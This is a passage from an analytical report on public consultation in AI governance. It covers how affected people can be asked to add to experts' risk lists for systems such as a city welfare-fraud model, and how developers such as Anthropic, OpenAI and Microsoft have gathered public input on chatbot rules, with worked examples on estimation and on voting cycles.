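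Later work has extended such tools but has not settled whether they identify the risks that affected people would. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that 50 developers rated model-drafted risk reports above those published with existing models, but the study measured the developers' opinions of the reports, not which harms the reports left out. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) summarises research in which models asked to list AI risks often gave general concerns such as privacy and bias and overlooked harms specific to one field. Some of that research dates from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker, so today's models may produce better lists.

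Another approach is to have a model simulate the affected people. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses simulated stakeholders to show how assessments of one system can conflict, but notes that they may not capture the complexity of real situations and suggests adding feedback from real people. Rastogi and colleagues tested a similar approach with a small open model. When they told it which group to represent, its ratings correlated only weakly with that group's (about 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Without that instruction, the correlation was close to zero. Larger models may do better, but a developer would still need ratings from real people to check them.

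| Study | Whose view | Compared with | What counted as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues | Authors of 575,000 Reddit posts | The MIT list of 24 risk types | A harm with no match on the other list |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Raters from one demographic group | All other raters | An image that only the group marked as unsafe |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Members of the group targeted | Outsiders | The share of chats judged to break a rule |
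| Kim and colleagues | 20 regional university students and graduates | Nobody | Not counted |
| Li and colleagues | 960 Americans | Eight experts | A failure that the experts identified and participants did not |
| Brauner and colleagues | 1,100 Germans | 119 AI experts | A higher or lower rating of the same item |
| *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* | People who read or discussed a story | People given no story | A wider spread over 17 types of harm |

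Only the Reddit study compares an open list of risks from the public with an experts' list, and it covers AI in general. A city deciding whether to consult benefit recipients about a particular system needs to know how many risks of that system they would add to its own experts' list.

### An invented example: how many risks are left?

Suppose a city plans to score welfare applicants for fraud. Its experts list 40 risks. Benefit recipients, working separately, list 20, and 12 of these are also on the experts' list. Consultation has added 8 risks, so the city now knows of 48. These numbers are invented.

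The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many risks nobody has listed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later check how many of a second catch have marks. Here, the recipients listed 12 of the experts' 40 risks, or 30%. If they also noticed 30% of all the risks there are, then their 20 risks are 30% of the total:

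total ≈ 40 × 20 / 12 ≈ 67

About 19 risks would then remain unseen. Of the 27 or so that the experts missed, consultation would have found 8.

The method assumes that the two groups work independently and that every risk is equally easy to notice. Both assumptions fit a list of AI risks poorly. Some risks are obvious to everyone, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared risks are obvious. Among the rest, the experts listed 30, the recipients listed 10 and 2 risks appear on both lists, so the estimate is 30 × 10 / 2 = 150, or 160 with the obvious ones included. The estimate can also be too high if experts notice mainly technical faults and recipients mainly problems at the benefits office, because the two lists will then overlap little.

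The estimate also depends on which entries are judged to match. If a strict reader found 9 matches instead of 12, it would rise to 89, and if a generous reader found 15, it would fall to 53. This judgment made a large difference in Rowe and colleagues' comparison, where Reddit covered 54% of the MIT list when only full matches counted and 88% when partial matches counted too.

The method also assumes that every entry is a real risk and that the system doesn't change between the two lists. Even if all the assumptions held, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 48 to 83. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning that a list of 48 is probably incomplete, and it shouldn't appear in an impact assessment as a count.

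Finding a risk doesn't mean anybody deals with it, and acknowledging a risk is easier than reducing it. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the severity ratings from the survey of 272 experts, and finds no correlation (−0.16, with a margin of error from −0.54 to 0.28).

If the city acted on a new risk six times in ten when it had to answer the people who raised it, and twice in ten when it did not, it would act on 4.8 of the 8 new risks with that duty and 1.6 without it. If a qualifier such as "where appropriate" also let the city skip consultation half the time, the 1.6 would fall to an average of 0.8.

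At these rates, better consultation methods could hardly make up for the missing duty to answer. If two in ten risks are dealt with, recipients would have to find 24 new ones for 4.8 to be dealt with, and the experts missed only 27. But the rates of six and two in ten are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them.

### A trial that would test the duty itself

None of these studies compares assessments of the same system under binding and nonbinding consultation rules. The environmental evidence doesn't allow that comparison either, because nearly all of it comes from agencies that had to answer comments. The EU AI Act contains no binding duty to consult that researchers could study, so they would have to create one themselves.

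Researchers could recruit teams that build or buy AI systems, give every team the same proposal for a welfare-fraud model, and pay them to assess and improve it. Each team would start with the same list of risks identified by experts. The teams allowed to consult would all have access to a panel of benefit recipients, and consulting it would take each of them the same amount of time. The researchers would then randomly assign the teams to four groups.

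| Group | Must the team consult? | Must it answer? | Must it publish? | Can an outsider enforce the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | No, and it has no access to the panel | No | No | No |
| Soft duty, in the GDPR's words | Only "where appropriate" | No | No | Only by showing that it was appropriate |
| Duty to ask | Yes | No | No | Yes, an independent reviewer checks that it asked |
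| Binding duty | Yes | Yes, in writing | Yes | Yes, recipients can ask the reviewer to withhold approval |

The third group makes it possible to separate the effect of hearing objections from the effect of having to answer them. If teams that only had to ask changed their systems as much as teams that also had to reply, the case for the extra paperwork would be weak.

The researchers could also build some faults into the model. For example, it might treat frequent changes of address as suspicious, which would flag people who had fled a violent partner. Since the researchers know how many faults they planted, they could measure what share each group finds, without relying on capture-recapture. But planted faults include only harms the researchers thought of, so the recipients should also list risks freely.

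Scenario writing is one way to get those lists. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 52 EU residents, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers to each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news in five years' time. The groups were the same size and did the same task, which makes it easier to compare them fairly.

The trial would mainly measure whether each team consulted anyone, how many risks it recorded beyond the experts' list, and how many of those risks led to a change in the system. Judges who don't know which group a team was in should decide whether each risk is new and whether the change reduces it. At least some of the judges should be benefit recipients, because a panel of only engineers might dismiss the harms the trial is supposed to detect.

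A smaller effect needs a larger trial. If the true rates were six and two in ten, about 20 new risks in each group would be enough to show the difference reliably. If they were four and three in ten, each group would need about 350. Decisions by the same team are related, so both numbers would need to be larger in practice, and detecting the smaller effect would probably take more than a hundred teams.

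A paid exercise would still put less pressure on teams than real work does, because no team would lose a contract by admitting that its model was harmful, and an independent reviewer is less frightening than a lawsuit. Teams that volunteer are also probably more willing to listen than most, which would shrink the gap between the soft and binding groups. A data protection authority could run a more realistic test by randomly choosing organisations and asking them to show whom they consulted, or explain why they consulted nobody. It could then compare their next assessments with those of organisations it had not asked. This would test a duty to give reasons, which is much weaker than a duty to answer objections, but it would use real systems and need no new law.

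## Asking people what values AI should serve

When Amsterdam's Participation Council called the city's fraud model disproportionate, it made a value judgement that no experiment could have proved right or wrong. Companies that build chatbots constantly make similar judgements, such as whether a model should help write political adverts. Some have asked members of the public for their views and tried to turn the answers into something developers can use. Researchers call this value elicitation.

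### From a question to a model

Organisers first choose participants, who may be a cross-section of a country or people with a particular stake. They collect either general statements, such as "The AI should admit when it is unsure", or ratings of specific answers. They combine the replies, usually by counting votes or averaging scores. Then they write the result into a rule document or convert it into training data, and test whether the model behaves differently.

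Developers can train a model to follow written principles through constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, then judges which of two answers fits them better, and the developer trains it on those judgements. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

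With RLHF, nobody has to write the values down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that this makes them hard to control or even state clearly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of paid raters.

Training a model on a written principle does not guarantee that the model will follow it. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet measured how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle. In its tests, the models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. A public vote for "be more compassionate" may therefore have less effect than a vote for "do not insult people".

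### The early exercises

The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

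The organisers then selected statements based on the votes they received, grouped them and rewrote them as principles by hand. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) records that four people did this rewriting, two from the Collective Intelligence Project and two from Anthropic.

Polis also sorts voters into groups that vote alike, and it can favour statements that do well in every group. Roughly, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 800 voters form one group and 200 form another:

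| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple vote count favours X, and the product favours Y. The product protects the small group, but it also removes whatever people disagree about most. In the 2023 exercise, it removed statements that set individual liberty against collective welfare from the public's list. A developer could learn from the list what most Americans accept, but not how to handle the issues that divide them.

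*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of rule by the majority, which is partly right. The product is stricter than a bare majority, but it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to show up as a voting group. Disabled people, for example, may vote like everyone else on most statements and be outvoted on the few that matter to them.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two lists overlapped by about half. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and maths. Yet Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models, on respect for disability rights, according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025). Anthropic's own staff wrote much of what Claude follows today. Carlsmith (2026) describes helping to write it in *Video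 and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*.

OpenAI ran a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI in the same period. It funded ten teams across 12 countries to test ways of involving the public, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the teams found opinions often shifted, recruitment was biased, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine.

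For PRISM, a dataset from 2024, some 1,500 people in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. They chose what to talk about, although the organisers steered some conversations towards values or controversy. Because the dataset links ratings to the people who gave them, researchers could see that the models' ranking changed with who was rating them and what they had discussed. But PRISM was a research resource, so no developer had promised to act on the results.

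### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before revising it in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company acknowledged that the studies were not yet representative, although they informed some edits.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed that August. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 invented chatbot requests and gave reasons. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

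Participants never saw the Model Spec. Researchers compared their views with it by prompting a reasoning model to rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of replies, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 80% is high but leaves a lot of disagreement. The ranker had also learned from human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, and this may have raised the figure. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

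The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes either by having a person read the responses and draft proposals, or by having a model draft proposals and test which ones brought the ranker into closer agreement with participants. The human approach could catch subtleties that the automated one missed, such as participants wanting the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

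OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) sets out some of the outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
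| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

The adopted proposal clarified a rule that OpenAI already had, and the erotica proposal matched the company's stated intentions. Only the proposal it refused would have changed a principle. Three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI had said that it was less likely to adopt changes at the higher levels of the Spec. Public input is therefore least likely to change the highest level, which contains the rules that users and app builders cannot override.

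OpenAI had a reasonable case for refusing. Participants judged one reply at a time, and someone who likes one targeted campaign message may not be considering the effect of a million of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) makes a similar point about the limits of brief ranking exercises and notes that the company has the final say. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, so they had no chance to object that it had misread their views.

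### Written reasons and a public draft in 2026

A ranking shows which reply people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026, contains the reasons the same participants gave. For each request, participants scored six ready-made criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

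The researchers published a full version and a short version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request and leaves out any that conflict. One request asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Under one criterion in the full version, the reply should give arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion, while under another it should reach a conclusion itself. The short version keeps only the first idea and calls for thorough pros and cons. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

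They tested the criteria on 982 people, 685 of them from the original study. Each person was given some of 140 requests and ranked three replies to each one: the reply the crowd had liked best in the original study and two rewritten versions of it. When two replies were compared, individuals preferred the one that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, while the crowd's average ranking favored it about 75% of the time. The criteria would be expected to predict the average better than individual choices if people disagree.

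The short version predicted the rankings as well as the full one. But all three options were versions of the crowd's favourite, so the test could not show what someone who disliked it lost when the conflicting criteria were dropped.

OpenAI appears to be continuing this work. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes investing in public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

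Microsoft used a more familiar method in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own models and asked for comments. Microsoft AI called this a public consultation in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it in a Reuters interview as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

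This resembles the comment period on a draft environmental impact statement. People can read the whole document and object to any part of it, which OpenAI's participants could not do. But people choose whether to respond, and those with time to study 37 pages on AI conduct are likely to be specialists, companies and campaigners. OpenAI's recruited participants were probably closer to ordinary users.

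### Who decided what to do with the answers

No law required these exercises, so as duties they fail all four tests. Some organisers nevertheless published results or gave reasons voluntarily.

| Exercise | Must the developer consult? | Did it answer? | Did it publish? | Can an outsider enforce it? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | No | In part, by comparing the public's list with its own | Yes, the public's principles | No | Anthropic |
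| Democratic Inputs, 2023–24 | No | No individual answers | Yes, the teams' findings | No | OpenAI |
| PRISM, 2024 | No | Not applicable, as no decision depended on it | Yes, the data | No | Whoever trains on the data |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | No | In part, with reasons for two proposals it did not adopt | Yes, the data | No | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| CoVal, 2026 | No | Not applicable, as it made no proposals | Yes, the data | No | Whoever uses the data |
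| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | No | Not yet | Yes, the draft | No | Microsoft |

The developers were better at publishing their consultation results than most organisations that write data protection assessments. An outsider can download OpenAI's data and look for a popular demand that the company ignored. But outsiders can't tell from the data how the company weighed the public's preferences against its product plans and safety policy in its internal review.

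A company that doesn't have to respond to public advice can use it selectively. It might collect ten proposals, adopt the two it had already planned, and announce that the public had shaped its rules. There is no evidence in the record that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. OpenAI's account of the proposals it rejected suggests that it did not, although it could have left those rejections out.

### The most exposed people and a representative sample

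An organiser who wants to find risks needs to consult the people most exposed to them, because one person with the right experience may be enough to reveal a harm. Settling values requires a representative sample of a population, because it depends on how many people hold each view and how strongly.

Rotterdam shows why one exercise rarely both measures public opinion and finds risks. The city has about 670,000 residents, of whom some 30,000 receive benefits. A random sample of 1,000 residents would measure the city's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but it would include only about 45 recipients. The margin of error for recipients' views would be about 15 points, and perhaps none of the 45 would have fled a violent partner or had their benefits wrongly stopped. A panel of 45 recipients chosen for such experiences would find more risks, but could not measure opinion across the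 city.

Oversampling is a partial solution. The city could survey 500 recipients and 500 other residents, then give each recipient less weight when estimating the view of the whole city. This would give a good picture of both groups, but a survey is still a poor way to hear about harms that nobody thought to ask about.

It makes more sense to have recipients identify what could go wrong first, and then have a representative sample of residents weigh those harms against the savings. In the reverse order, residents would approve or reject a system whose harms nobody had described to them.

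Even a representative sample doesn't settle how much each person's view should count. In the Rotterdam sample, about 955 people would gain from lower spending without being scored by the fraud model, and 45 would be scored. The 955 could sincerely vote for a model they would find intolerable if it scored them. People who care about the right to be heard would want the 45 to have more than 4.5% of the influence.

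The developers' exercises mostly recruited general samples and asked participants to judge replies as a user would, which leaves out other people a reply affects. One of CoVal's requests asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. OpenAI's participants had to read English, which excludes most women in rural Senegal, where French is the official language. The short list of criteria asks a reply to mention gender equality, so participants did think of those women, but their concern is not the same as the women's own views.

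*Decentralising LLM Alignment* describes projects that work with particular communities. In one, 44 people helped identify their community's norms. In another, native speakers of eight languages were paid to write 900 harmful prompts reflecting local and global harms. These projects are better suited than the larger ones to finding risks, but both kinds share a weakness. According to the paper, participants supply input but have no power over the final model.

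### Who writes the question

OpenAI settled much of its survey's content before anyone took part. The researchers built the requests around 12 themes from the existing Model Spec, such as fairness and political manipulation, and a model wrote the replies. Participants could express a strong view on how a chatbot should discuss politics, but they could not use the survey to object to training on people's data without consent, which many Reddit users complain about.

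CoVal let participants write their own criteria, but its scoring favoured the ready-made ones. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the participant who added a criterion saw and rated it, so its weight could not exceed 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated could reach 10 × 2 = 20. Giving more weight to widely rated criteria is sensible, but here the organisers had decided which criteria many people would rate.

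Collective Constitutional AI was more open, since anyone's statement could go to a vote. But participants voted only on which rules a chatbot should follow, not on whether Anthropic should build or release one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should extend to a system's infrastructure, objectives and design. It separates this "collective control" from the narrower task of fitting a model's behaviour to people's values.

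Microsoft's consultation comes after the company has settled on human control as its guiding aim, so commenters are more likely to change a paragraph than the aim. The Aarhus Convention addresses this problem by requiring public involvement "when all options are open." Open questions have drawbacks too, because the replies are harder to compare and many will concern things a developer can't change.

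### When views conflict

Suppose three people must decide how a chatbot should respond when a user asks whether universal basic income is a good idea. The chatbot could present both sides, give a verdict or decline to answer.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Both sides | Verdict | Decline |
| Ben | Verdict | Decline | Both sides |
| Chloe | Decline | Both sides | Verdict |

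Each person's ranking is reasonable. Ben, for example, thinks that false balance is worse than silence. Now take the options two at a time:

- Ana and Chloe prefer both sides to a verdict, so both sides wins 2–1.
- Ana and Ben prefer a verdict to declining, so the verdict wins 2–1.
- Ben and Chloe prefer declining to both sides, so declining wins 2–1.

The group's preferences form a cycle, with each option losing to another by the same margin. If the organiser holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An organiser who wants the chatbot to decline can therefore start with a vote between presenting both sides and giving a verdict. Presenting both sides wins that vote and then loses to declining.

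*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* proposes rules that choose the ranking closest to everyone's own, with protection for minority views. Here, closeness alone produces a three-way tie. If distance is the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree, Ana's ranking is 0 from her own and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 4. Ben's and Chloe's rankings also total 4, and the other three possible rankings each total 5.

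The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's views of those two, and prevent one person's preferences from always deciding the result.

Asking people is still worthwhile even though majority votes can form cycles. If all rankings were equally likely, three voters choosing among three options would produce a cycle only one time in 18. If opinions run along a single scale, such as from more to less cautious, and everyone prefers options closer to their own position, majority votes can't form a cycle. The larger practical problem is that different reasonable methods give different winners, and the developer usually chooses the method after seeing the data.

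Scores like CoVal's avoid Arrow's result because they record how strongly people feel. But they assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's. Suppose six people rate a criterion +2 and four rate it −4. The average is −0.4, so the criterion counts as something to avoid, although most people favoured it. That is a good outcome if the four would suffer real harm, but a bad one if they simply tend to give extreme scores.

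A developer can also avoid a single answer by letting users choose. OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several defaults that reflect different values. Ana, Ben and Chloe could then each have the reply they prefer, but this doesn't work for tailored political messages, because the person who receives the message did not choose the setting.

### Should the answers bind developers?

The main argument for binding input is legitimacy. A few unelected companies set the rules for systems that more than a billion people use. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Daly argues that communities deserve a say as well as the people who build the models, and notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. Yet *Crypto x AI, AI x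 Crypto* concludes that developers have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they profit more from some answers than others. OpenAI's survey is only weak evidence of this, since erotica and tailored political messages could both have earned it money. The conflict probably matters more for questions that developers don't ask, such as how hard a chatbot should try to keep people talking. Requiring developers to follow the answers would not help with those questions unless someone else wrote the survey.

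Opponents reply that majorities can be wrong or hostile. In a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, a binding vote might require a chatbot to refuse advice to gay teenagers. Supporters can answer that democracies already limit majorities with constitutional rights, and could limit a binding vote in the same way. This is a good answer as long as the developer doesn't write the limits, because a company that decides which results are unacceptable can still veto the vote.

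Participants may also know too little. OpenAI's participants ranked replies in isolation, without weighing the risks of large-scale use. Supporters of consultation would give people more time and information, and environmental decisions on long-lasting problems tend to be stronger when participants have reasoned with one another. But deliberation is expensive, so it usually involves fewer people, and those who have spent several weekends with experts no longer think like the public they represent.

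Others would leave the decision to experts or elected bodies. Experts understand the systems better, but knowing how often a model makes mistakes doesn't settle how many mistakes are acceptable. Elected bodies have a stronger claim because voters can remove them, whereas nobody voted for OpenAI's 1,000 participants. A parliament can prohibit discrimination or require a safety test, but it is less able to write hundreds of detailed rules on a chatbot's behaviour and revise them every few months. No single parliament represents a chatbot's users in 100 countries, either. Elected lawmakers also removed the firm consultation duty from the AI Act.

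In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people to consider abortion law, among other subjects. The assembly's recommendations were not binding, but the resolution creating it required the government to respond to each one in parliament. The assembly recommended a much more liberal abortion law, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum.

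A duty to answer public proposals would also suit AI developers' rule documents. A company could still refuse a popular but dangerous proposal, but it would have to publish how many people supported the proposal and why it refused. The conflict of interest would remain, since a company can always find a respectable reason, but outsiders could compare the reasons over time and notice if the company cited safety only when refusing unprofitable proposals.

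Participants could also check whether the company had understood them. OpenAI skipped this step in 2025, but the CoVal team later persuaded 685 of the original participants to return for a follow-up study. These participants could have reviewed the proposals that OpenAI drew from their answers.
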